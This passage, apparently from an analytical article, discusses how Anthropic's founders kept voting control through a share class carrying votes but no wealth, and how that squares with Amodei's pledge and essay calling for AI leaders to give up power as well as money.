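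There is a reasonable case for separating money from votes. If votes went with the shares, founders who kept their promise would hand control of Anthropic to stock-market investors, who may care less about safety than the founders do. But the separation also means that the pledge addresses the worry about personal fortunes in Amodei's January essay, but not Kamath's question to him about whether the right person was in charge.

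Large gifts can also be a form of power. If the usual pattern holds, the donors or people they appoint would decide which diseases, universities or policy groups receive $112 billion. A tax would let elected representatives decide how to spend the same money. In his January essay, Amodei asked the leaders of the AI boom to give up power as well as wealth. He and his co-founders have promised to give up most of their wealth, but ten months after the essay they accepted a share that carries votes and no wealth.
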